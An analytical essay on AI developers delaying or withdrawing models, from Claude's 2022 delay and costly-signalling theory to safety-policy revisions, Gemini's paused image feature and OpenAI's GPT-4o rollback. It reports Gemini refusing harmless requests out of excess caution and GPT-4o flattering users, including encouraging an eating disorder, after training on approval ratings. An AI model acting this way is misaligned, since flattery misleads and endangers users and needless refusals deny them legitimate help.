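Anthropic did not keep letting others lead, and Perrigo notes that Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable system on the market. Amodei has called the 2022 decision a "one-time overhang". Some critics therefore object less to the delay than to the company's existence, arguing that another developer of leading models adds to competitive pressure however carefully it behaves. Anthropic replies that it cannot do useful safety research on such models without building them.

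### How the two delays compare

Anthropic's behaviour matched its stated motive more closely than Google's did. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid starting a race, which was no longer a reason to wait once the race had begun. Google said its chatbot did not meet its standards for safety and fairness. A competitor's launch did not fix those failings, but Google responded to it by lowering one of the standards.

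Google also publicized its chatbots more than Anthropic did. It had published Meena's test scores and presented LaMDA at a conference, so it gained scientific credit for systems that outsiders could not check. Shazeer, De Freitas and other colleagues objected to the delay in release, and by February 2023 investors were punishing Google for being behind. Anthropic did not advertise Claude in 2022, so nobody could accuse it of withholding the model as a publicity stunt, as critics had accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-2. Anthropic benefited later, when it told the story of its delay. Perrigo found that many people concerned with AI safety trusted Amodei more than Altman because they saw the delay as putting safety before money. Writers on costly signals soon cited it as an example.

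The cost of Anthropic's decision is hard to quantify. Perrigo wrote that it "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars", but gave no calculation. Amodei calls it "very commercially expensive" and says Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Neither can know how Claude would have sold. ChatGPT's success is a poor guide, since Anthropic would have needed the computers and staff to support that many users, and being first does not guarantee popularity. Google's losses are easier to see, but their causes are no easier to separate. It lost two leading researchers and its position as the obvious leader in AI because of its delay, while the $100 billion loss was at least partly due to rushing.

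By waiting, Anthropic gained several months to do safety research on a strong model and a reputation that helped it stand out. Google gained time to improve LaMDA and avoided some embarrassment. Microsoft, which moved faster, soon had to limit the length of Bing's conversations after users reported aggressive and disturbing replies.

### The two companies in 2026

Google later recovered from a market value of a little over $1.2 trillion in December 2022. By February 2026 it was worth $3.9 trillion, according to Fortune (2026), which described the company as "back on offense". The $100 billion lost over Bard and a further fall in 2024 over Gemini's images were small by comparison. Shazeer and De Freitas had returned to Google in 2024. In December 2025, three years after ChatGPT had alarmed Google, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported panic at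 OpenAI.

According to Reuters, Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. It pulled ahead in late 2025, when it released a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In the same article, Amodei still described a struggle between the company's mission and the pressure to survive. On 1 June Anthropic announced a confidential filing to sell shares to the public, a week before OpenAI, which was seeking a valuation of around $1 trillion.

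Anthropic's setback in the consumer market has lasted longer. OpenAI still earns much of its revenue from people who pay for ChatGPT, while Anthropic grew mainly by selling to businesses. Amodei's remark about giving up the consumer lead was still true in 2026, but the lead mattered less than it had seemed to in 2023.

These recoveries do not show that waiting is safe. Google could live on its search advertising while it caught up, and Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion by the time of Perrigo's profile. A company with less money might not have survived the same delay. Amodei also could not have known in 2022 that the market for programming tools would make up for what he was giving up.

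## How outsiders can tell costly restraint from advertising: the argument of 2023

Outsiders largely have to take Anthropic's word for why it delayed Claude, just as they have to take OpenAI's for why it withheld GPT-2. Economists and political scientists have spent decades studying situations like this, in which one side knows something the other cannot check and has a reason to misrepresent it. For example, a government that does not want to fight may still threaten to.

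Signalling theory is about how the better-informed side can make itself believed. *Signaling*, an entry in the glossary of the online forum LessWrong, defines a signal as an action that is more likely, or less costly, if the information it conveys is true. Any company can say that it cares about safety, so outsiders learn little from the statement. They learn more when a company gives up a year of sales, provided that a company that did not care would have kept selling.

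### "Decoding Intentions"

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wrote it mainly for policymakers, who might misread what a rival government or a company intended to do with AI. Two of the three case studies were about governments, and the third was about companies releasing language models.

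They defined costly signals as statements or actions that make the sender lose politically, reputationally or financially if the sender fails to keep a promise or carry out a threat. They distinguished four kinds, following *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021), a study from the University of Hong Kong.

- *Tying hands* means making a promise that is expensive to break. A company that publicly commits to testing its models will be embarrassed if someone finds that it skipped the tests.
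- *Sunk costs* are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as the money to build a large testing facility.
- *Instalment costs* fall due in the future. A company might agree to let others verify its systems for years, or to keep accounts of how it uses the AI chips in its data centres.
- *Reducible costs* are paid up front, but the sender can recover some of them later. Research into models whose workings people can understand costs money now, but may pay off if those models prove easier to repair or sell.

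The general definition fits tying hands better than sunk costs, because a company bears sunk costs whether or not it keeps its word. In all four cases, an insincere sender would find the expense harder to justify than a sincere one would.

Imbrie and his co-authors used Claude's delay as an example of instalment costs, since Anthropic had accepted the loss of future revenue. They wrote that Anthropic had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", a phrase that several newspapers later quoted. They contrasted the delay with the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. The card disclosed many of the model's faults, which took work and risked embarrassment, but they thought it was a less successful signal of commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it.

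The delay in releasing Claude is good evidence that Anthropic gave something up, but it is an odd example of a signal, because outsiders learned of it only afterward. The report also credited Anthropic with wanting to promote better industry norms rather than to win a larger market share later. The delay alone cannot show that, because a company seeking market share might also have waited.

### The dispute between Altman and Toner

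Toner was CSET's director of strategy and also sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. The report she co-wrote compared OpenAI unfavourably with a competitor.

Sam Altman was displeased, especially because the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI's data collection. According to a *New York Times* article, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, Altman called Toner and told her that the report "could cause problems". She replied that it was merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board. He accepted, then emailed OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her and that he and Toner disagreed about how much damage the report had done.

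The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), a Bloomberg report, gives as one of Altman's reasons his fear that regulators would take criticism from a board member as a sign of deeper problems at OpenAI. This is an argument about signals, since directors seldom criticise their own company in public and outsiders pay attention when one does.

Altman then tried to have Toner removed from the board. People who spoke to Bloomberg said he told some directors that Tasha McCauley, another independent board member, had said "Helen's obviously got to go". When board members asked McCauley whether she wanted Toner removed, she said that was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection.

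Some directors believed Altman was trying to turn them against each other. On 16 November, four of the board's six members voted to dismiss him. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter saying they might follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. By late on 21 November, the two sides had agreed on his return. Toner, McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left the board. Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal and then changed his mind.

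The report contributed to this crisis, but the directors had other grievances. Toner later said the board was "already talking pretty seriously" about firing Altman when the dispute over her paper broke out (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She accused him of withholding information from the board for years, and said its members had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. During the talks about his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting directors' views, but the board worried that people would think it had fired him only for that. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's report on a 2026 trial, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

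Sutskever also disapproved of Toner's report. In a deposition in October 2025, he called it strange for her to have written and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He had supported removing her at one point.

OpenAI's structure was supposed to be a strong commitment to safety, since a non-profit board could dismiss the chief executive even if investors objected. But the board could not sustain its decision to dismiss Altman once employees threatened to leave. Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had just lost a fight with Altman, so they were not neutral, but they had seen the failure of a safeguard that outsiders could only have taken on trust.

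### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when withholding a model is a useful signal. Suppose withholding brings the developer publicity worth 30 and costs it an amount *c* in lost sales. An insincere developer considers only those two figures, while a sincere one also believes that release would do harm and values avoiding that harm at 40. Releasing the model is worth 0 to both.

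| Cost of withholding | Insincere developer | Sincere developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 30 + 40 − 10 = 60 |
| 50 | 30 − 50 = −20 | 30 + 40 − 50 = 20 |
| 80 | 30 − 80 = −50 | 30 + 40 − 80 = −10 |

At a cost of 10, both developers gain by withholding the model, so outsiders can't tell from the decision whether a developer is sincere. At any cost between 30 and 70, such as 50, only the sincere developer gains, so withholding distinguishes the two. Above 70, even the sincere developer releases the model, so outsiders can't conclude from a release that a developer was indifferent to the harm.

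Real companies are less predictable, because managers misjudge the costs and disagree with one another. An outsider can allow for this by estimating how often each kind of developer withholds. Suppose half of 100 developers are sincere, and all the sincere ones withhold. If withholding is cheap and 80% of the insincere ones do it too, 50 sincere and 40 insincere developers withhold. A developer that withholds then has a 50 in 90 chance of being sincere, or about 56%, which is barely above the outsider's initial estimate of 50%. If withholding is expensive and only 10% of the insincere ones do it, the chance is 50 in 55, or about 91%.

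This calculation applies Bayes' rule. If *p* is the outsider's initial belief that the developer is sincere, and *q* is the share of insincere developers that withhold, the new belief is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). The result depends heavily on the initial belief. Someone who starts at 10% moves to about 12% after a cheap signal and to about 53% after an expensive one. Two reasonable people can therefore see a company withhold a model and disagree about its motives.

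A convincing signal shows only that the developer believes in the danger. The 40 in the example is the developer's own estimate of the harm, which may be badly wrong. OpenAI's staff could have been sincere about GPT-2 in 2019 and still have overestimated the harm people would do with it.

The example also assumes that people interpret costs sensibly, but those who read about a withheld model usually see only a headline and a company statement, with no figure for the cost. A survey could test whether the figure matters by describing the same withheld model to different groups and varying the stated loss of sales.

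### What breaks the signal

Outsiders often cannot tell how much withholding a model cost the developer. If those in the example think costs of 10 and 50 are equally likely, they would expect 45% of insincere developers to withhold, the average of 80% and 10%. Seeing a model withheld would then raise their estimate of the chance that its developer is sincere to only about 69%. A developer whose cost was 50 therefore gets less credit than it deserves, and one whose cost was 10 gets more. Publishing sales forecasts or computing budgets would help, but companies have commercial reasons to keep these secret.

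A developer can also reduce its losses by selling restricted access. If withholding a model from everyone else costs 50 and a few chosen customers pay 35 for it, the insincere developer comes out ahead by 15. This problem arose with GPT-3, because the arrangement that let OpenAI control misuse also let it charge for every use. Restricted access may still be the safest way to offer a model, but it is weak evidence of sacrifice.

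Some delays lose a company no sales because the product is not ready. If a company needs six more months to obtain enough chips or finish its software, it can announce a six-month delay for safety, and an insincere developer keeps the full publicity benefit of 30. Sceptics can raise this possibility about the delay of Claude's release in 2022.

Publicity is therefore as important as cost. A developer that withholds a model without telling anyone gains no publicity, so in the example even a cost of 10 would deter an insincere developer, while a sincere one would still gain 30. Quiet restraint is the best evidence of sincerity, but outsiders cannot learn from it until somebody reveals it. If the developer expects to reveal it later and be admired, it has only postponed the publicity.

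A signal can also lose its value because people trust it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI companies show good intentions, raises the problem of how a signal's meaning changes when people have perverse incentives to send it. Suppose outsiders come to admire restraint so much that the publicity from withholding a release is worth 60 instead of 30. An insincere developer that loses 50 by withholding now gains 10 overall, so withholding no longer distinguishes sincere developers from insincere ones.

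*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two further problems. The paper is about how the United States could assure rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but both problems also apply to companies. In the *power shift problem*, a sender may later gain so much from breaking its word that the original sacrifice looks trivial. A company might give up $1 billion in sales today to win trust, then abandon its caution when a new model is worth $100 billion. In the *type shift problem*, the sender's intentions change. A company can replace its managers, or its managers can change their minds, especially as they get closer to having great power. Restraint in 2022 is therefore weaker evidence of what the same company would do in 2026.

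### Criti-hype

Many critics doubt that a company's warning about its own product can be good evidence. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its technology and turns them into fears. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects this to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta encourages investors to believe that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta has built a mind-control ray repeats Meta's claim and gives it free advertising.

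Vinsel aimed his idea at the critics, but people soon applied it to companies that issue the warnings themselves. A Vice podcast with him applied it to predictions that AI will destroy humanity, with the remark that people say technologies could ruin us all "when they're selling something". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026), Marcus accused Anthropic of having "played the media like a fiddle" when it added guardrails to a model it had held back and then put it on sale. He compared this with GPT-2.

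In terms of the worked example, these critics think the publicity is worth far more than 30 and the lost sales are close to zero. They are sometimes right, and the example shows why their suspicion is reasonable when withholding a model loses few sales. They go too far when they infer that the danger is invented, because a true warning can also be good publicity. To support that inference, they would need separate evidence about what the model can do.

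The theory of criti-hype is also hard to test unless its supporters say what would change their minds. If they treat a withheld model as marketing and a released one as proof that the warnings were false, nothing the company does can count against the theory. A delay ought to count against it if the company kept quiet about the delay, or if the delay plainly cost more than any publicity could be worth.

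### Rules written in advance

A developer that decides case by case can claim to have found a danger whenever a warning would be good for business. Capability thresholds make this harder because the developer sets them in advance. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) calls such rules *if-then commitments*, which require the developer to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. He presents them as a way to prepare for risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

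Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the month before *Decoding Intentions* appeared. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the policy defined levels of ability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which sorted risks into four grades. OpenAI promised not to release a model that it rated above "medium".

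These policies tie a company's hands by making it more embarrassing to release a dangerous model. In the example, an insincere developer facing a cost of 50 loses 20 by withholding the model and nothing by releasing it, so it prefers to release it. If breaking a public promise would lose it more than 20 in reputation, it withholds the model instead. Such a promise can therefore protect the public even from an insincere company. But if the company can rewrite the promise first and lose only 5 in reputation, it will do that and release the model.

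The policies have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards against the misuse of its models for weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before.

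### Rewriting the rules

Both companies have changed their policies repeatedly. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say it would consider releasing a model that presented a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same month, called one of the new thresholds for cyber attacks vague and found it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would require from its misuse safeguards.

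OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The first framework had set its highest threshold for persuasion at content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society as a whole would have to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from watching for it.

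Anthropic made smaller changes in 2025. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard attached to the stronger safeguards it activated that month. The standard no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which they could do without stealing the model. That may be right, but the timing gave critics reason to say that the company had adjusted the standard to what it could achieve.

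The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

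Anthropic retained some promises that depend on what its rivals do. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that its competitors have good safeguards, it will match those safeguards or delay. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free, as any company is, to pause when the policy does not require it.

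There is a serious case for these changes. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the February rewrite, was one of the best-known advocates of if-then commitments, and he had come to think that the old ones were too rigid. A company writing rules for models that do not exist yet will get some of them wrong, and its staff may waste effort on meeting the letter of a bad rule. A developer may also spend a long time unable to show that a model is safe while nobody can show that it is dangerous, as Anthropic did for more than nine months after May 2025. A company that halted alone for that long might fall behind its competitors without persuading anyone else that the danger was real.

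The worked example supports part of this argument. Once a rival has released a similar model, withholding prevents much less harm. If the harm avoided falls from 40 to 5, a sincere developer facing a cost of 50 would lose 15 by holding back, so it releases its model too. Sincere and insincere companies would therefore both want an exception for rivals' releases, so outsiders learn less about a company from a policy that includes one. The exception also lets the company judge how similar the rival's model is.

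*What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay by a critic of Anthropic, suggests that employees ask whether their leaders would break promises to avoid falling behind in the race. The February rewrite shows that the company could withdraw its original commitment to pause before that commitment faced its hardest test. It does not prove that the leaders would break promises, since Anthropic changed its policy openly and said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission.

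Some revisions have tied Anthropic's hands more tightly. The new policy requires regular published reports on risk, and since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of them and must approve the reviewers. The company also records every change in a public log, which makes it easier for outsiders to see when a promise has weakened. This increases the potential damage to its reputation, but only if someone reads the log and objects.

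Laws can impose penalties that a company cannot remove by editing its own policy. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices align with the Californian and European rules. It said that the Preparedness Framework still includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so those practices remain voluntary.

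## Gemini's paused image generation and quieter delays, 2024 to 2025

In February 2024 Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from generating images of people, after it had produced pictures of a dark-skinned Nazi soldier, a female pope and Black Founding Fathers of the United States. This was the best-known withdrawal of that year, but the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI set in 2023 would not have covered it, because they concern severe dangers such as help with making weapons.

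Google had added image generation on 1 February, when the chatbot was still called Bard. According to Android Authority's *Google Bard's latest update turns your words into AI images* (2024), the feature was free in most countries and used Imagen 2, a successor to the model Google had refused to release in 2022.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Google adds image generation to Bard, which it soon renames Gemini |
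| 21 February | Complaints spread on social media, and Google says the tool is "missing the mark" |
| 22 February | Google pauses the generation of images of people |
| 23 February | Google explains the fault and apologises at length |
| 27 February | Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, writes to staff |
| 28 August | Google announces the return of images of people |

The pause covered only pictures of people. On 26 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to The Express Tribune's *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). The pause lasted 188 days, until Google announced the feature's return, which Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reported.

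Google had launched the original feature for nearly everyone at once, but it restored images of people in stages. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, paying users who wrote in English got access first. The new version, built on Imagen 3, would not generate photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of children, or very violent or sexual scenes.

### A safety measure that caused the fault

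Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at Google, gave the company's explanation the day after the pause in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

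Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked, and Google declined to answer questions from the *Washington Post*, whose report the Anchorage Daily News ran as *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024). Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, suggested that Google might have been adding words to requests without showing users, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have been generating more pictures than it displayed and giving priority to those of people with darker skin. In Mitchell's example, the system makes ten pictures and shows four. If four of the ten depict people with darker skin, the user sees only those.

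Both methods change the request or the choice of results without changing the trained model. They cost much less than filtering billions of training images or retraining the model, and the *Post* reported that companies typically adopt them after bad publicity. As Mitchell described them, neither method checks whether the request already determines what the people should look like. A randomly chosen ethnicity is harmless in a picture of a chef but can make a picture of a German soldier in 1943 historically inaccurate. Hassabis said that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024).

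Google was trying to correct a real bias towards lighter skin, which was part of the reason it had kept the first Imagen closed in 2022. The *Post* had found that Stable Diffusion XL drew only non-white people, most of them dark-skinned, when asked for a person receiving social services, although 63% of food stamp recipients were white. OpenAI had added a similar correction to DALL-E in July 2022. Gemini's pictures went wrong because Google applied its safeguard to requests that did not need it, unlike Tay, which Microsoft took down because it had too few safeguards.

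Nobody outside Google knows how often Gemini produced such images. Before the pause, a *Post* reporter asked it for six kinds of picture, including a teacher and a gay couple, and it drew white people. The critics had picked their examples for effect, and some were less absurd than others. The Catholic Church does not allow female popes, but several cardinals then considered likely successors to Pope Francis were Black.

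### Politics or incompetence

The pictures spread through an X account called End of Wokeness, then through the psychologist Jordan Peterson and Elon Musk, who owns X and a rival AI company. They accused Google of forcing a political belief in diversity into its product. The *New York Post* put one of the pictures on its front page. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reported that Republicans in the House of Representatives shared the cover with the caption "Joe Biden's America", and observed that conservatives finally had concrete evidence for their suspicion of large technology companies.

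Google's own statements partly supported the critics. It had designed Gemini to vary the people it drew, and on the day before the pause it called this "generally a good thing". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that Google would keep doing it for open-ended requests (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*). The refusals made matters worse, since a user who asked for a picture of white people and was refused could reasonably take it as hostility, even if the model had merely classed the request as sensitive.

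Other critics thought Google had been careless. Its co-founder Sergey Brin agreed, saying "we definitely messed up" and blaming mostly a lack of thorough testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*, also reported that the technology writer Ben Thompson had called on Pichai to resign because of the company's culture. Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, quoted the pollster Nate Silver, who ranked Gemini "among the most disastrous product rollouts in the history of Silicon Valley".

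The images of Nazi soldiers as people of colour are the best evidence of carelessness, because it is hard to see whose politics they would serve. Google wanted Gemini to show a variety of people but evidently did not mean to produce historical errors. The political complaint still had some basis, since Brin admitted that Google did not know why its text model "leans left in many cases", though he added that rival chatbots did the same.

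Pichai partly agreed with both groups. In his memo, which NPR reviewed for Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*, he wrote that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". He promised mostly remedies for poor workmanship, such as better launch procedures and more *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

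Hardly anyone complained that Google had paused image generation. People objected to the pictures Gemini had produced, and many wanted Google to go further. Nobody accused Google of hype either, because admitting that Gemini got history wrong did not make it look impressive.

The episode continued to draw political criticism after the pause ended. In July 2025, nearly a year after Google had restored the feature, a US presidential order on AI (govinfo, 2025) cited a major model that had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order did not name Google. It covered models that the federal government buys, so the controversy over a free feature became part of an argument about who should get public contracts. NPR reported that policies to prevent such episodes had become a focus for David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI (Michigan Public, 2025).

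### What the fall in Alphabet's shares can show

Many accounts put the cost of the episode at more than $90 billion. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* used Dow Jones figures for the days after the pause. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 5.4%, cutting its market value from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion, a loss of $96.9 billion before rounding. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.3% over the same days.

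Some of Alphabet's fall might have happened anyway, because most shares lose value when the market does. Economists allow for this with an *event study*, which compares a share's actual return with the return they would have expected from the market's movement:

*abnormal return* = *share's return* − *β* × *market's return*

Here *β* (beta) measures how strongly the share usually follows the market. If Alphabet moves one for one with the S&P 500, *β* is 1 and the abnormal return is −5.4 − (−0.3) = −5.1 percentage points. A 5.1% fall from $1.798 trillion is about $92 billion, so adjusting for the market reduces the loss by only about $5 billion. Using the Nasdaq Composite, which holds more technology companies and fell 0.6%, gives an abnormal loss of 4.8 points, or about $86 billion. Raising *β* to 1.5 with the S&P 500 would change the result by only 0.15 points, because the market had barely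 moved.

The choice of index can still distort the size of Alphabet's loss. Brattle, an economic consultancy, warns in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) that news about one AI company often moves the shares of others. If investors sold Alphabet to buy its competitors, an index full of those competitors would rise, and Alphabet's loss relative to the index would look too large. Alphabet is also in both indexes that Fox Business used, so its own fall pulled them down slightly and made its relative loss look smaller.

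A much larger uncertainty is how much of the $92 billion loss, if any, the pause caused. Measuring that would require knowing how Alphabet's shares would have done if the same pictures had spread and Google had left the feature on. They might have fallen further. The event study compares Alphabet with the market, so it can't separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the pictures.

The timing suggests that the pause was not what worried investors. Google announced it on the Thursday morning, so anyone who disliked it could have sold that day or on Friday, but most of the fall came on the Monday. A Bloomberg report on TechCentral put that day's loss at $80 billion, roughly four-fifths of the total. By then people were also complaining about Gemini's written answers. *Google investors worried by latest AI blunders* (The Irish Times, 2024) reported that the chatbot had told some users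 it was "impossible to say" whether Musk's jokes were worse than Hitler. The AI Incident Database lists a Fox News report that Google had admitted on the Saturday to another "appalling" answer, in which Gemini failed to condemn paedophilia outright.

That Monday, Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, warned that people might come to see Google as "an unreliable source for AI". BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings* attributed the fall in Alphabet's shares to concern for the search business, which was on course to bring in nearly $200 billion that year. The paused feature was free, and losing it for a few weeks could not have cost Google anywhere near $92 billion in sales. Investors seem to have taken the episode as a sign that Google was bad at AI, as they had when Bard got a fact wrong the year before.

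Alphabet's shares recovered to a record high of $159.89 on 9 April, according to The Edge Singapore, less than seven weeks after the pause and while Gemini still could not generate images of people. On 26 April they rose 10% after strong results, adding almost $200 billion to Alphabet's value, about twice what it had lost in February. The Edge Malaysia put the new total at $2.15 trillion. Two years later Alphabet was worth $4.4 trillion, according to Liedtke's *Google shares hit all-time high on blowout earnings* (2026).

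The scandal may have hurt the share price despite the recovery. Growth in cloud computing helped drive the April jump, and the shares might have risen further without the scandal. But anyone who cites the fall as the cost of Gemini's mistake should also cite the rise, and neither figure isolates the cost of switching the feature off.

### Voice Engine, March 2024

Three OpenAI decisions from 2024 and 2025 are a partial check on the bias towards famous scandals, but they are not a random sample because OpenAI announced all three.

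On 29 March 2024, five weeks after Google's pause, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the company said it had developed the model in late 2022 and already used it for ChatGPT's preset voices. Since late 2023, a few partners had been testing it on the voices of particular people. OpenAI chose to "preview but not widely release" it because of the risk of impersonation, which it thought especially serious in an election year.

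The partners had to get explicit consent from the person whose voice they copied and tell listeners that an AI was speaking. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio so that it could trace recordings. Doctors at a hospital group linked to Brown University used the model to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for a school project.

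OpenAI wanted to give others time to prepare, and it urged banks to stop using customers' voices as proof of identity. Shevlane and Dafoe had pointed out that people tend to trust a caller who sounds like their boss, and nobody can remove that habit the way a bank can replace its voice check.

The Voice Engine announcement closely resembled that of GPT-2, with impressive samples and the hope of starting a discussion, but the response was calm. Wright (2024), in *AI experts weigh the opportunities & risks of OpenAI’s Voice Engine*, thought "the dangers are clear". Campus Technology's *OpenAI Testing AI-Generated Voice Mimicry in Limited Private Preview* (2024) noted that OpenAI had given no general release date and had recently shown its video generator, Sora, to selected testers in the same way. In 2019 Zhang had complained about a missing date, but the omission caused no comparable dispute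 in 2024.

Competitors were already ahead, and the start-up ElevenLabs had sold voice cloning to the public since 2023. OpenAI's caution therefore kept one good tool from fraudsters, who could still get the technology elsewhere. A year after the preview, OpenAI had still not released Voice Engine widely. It probably sacrificed little by waiting, because it could go on selling the preset voices, which used the same model. By the reasoning about costly signals, withholding Voice Engine is therefore only moderate evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, though few people seem to have doubted its motive.

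### The GPT-4o rollback, April 2025

OpenAI next withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which it had released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whatever they said. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. According to Bloomberg, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes ChatGPT's reply, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

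OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday and began restoring the previous version on the Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that sycophantic replies could be unsettling and cause distress, and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it called the problem a safety concern, citing mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

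The second account also explains how the fault arose. In the last phase of training, the model writes replies, and *reward signals* score them for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

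An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the frank reply wins by 7.6 to 5.4. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the individual scores haven't changed.

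A few of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But none of the tests a model had to pass measured sycophancy, OpenAI's other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched it, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same approval that had distorted the training, and if people enjoy flattery, they will also rate a flattering model highly in a trial.

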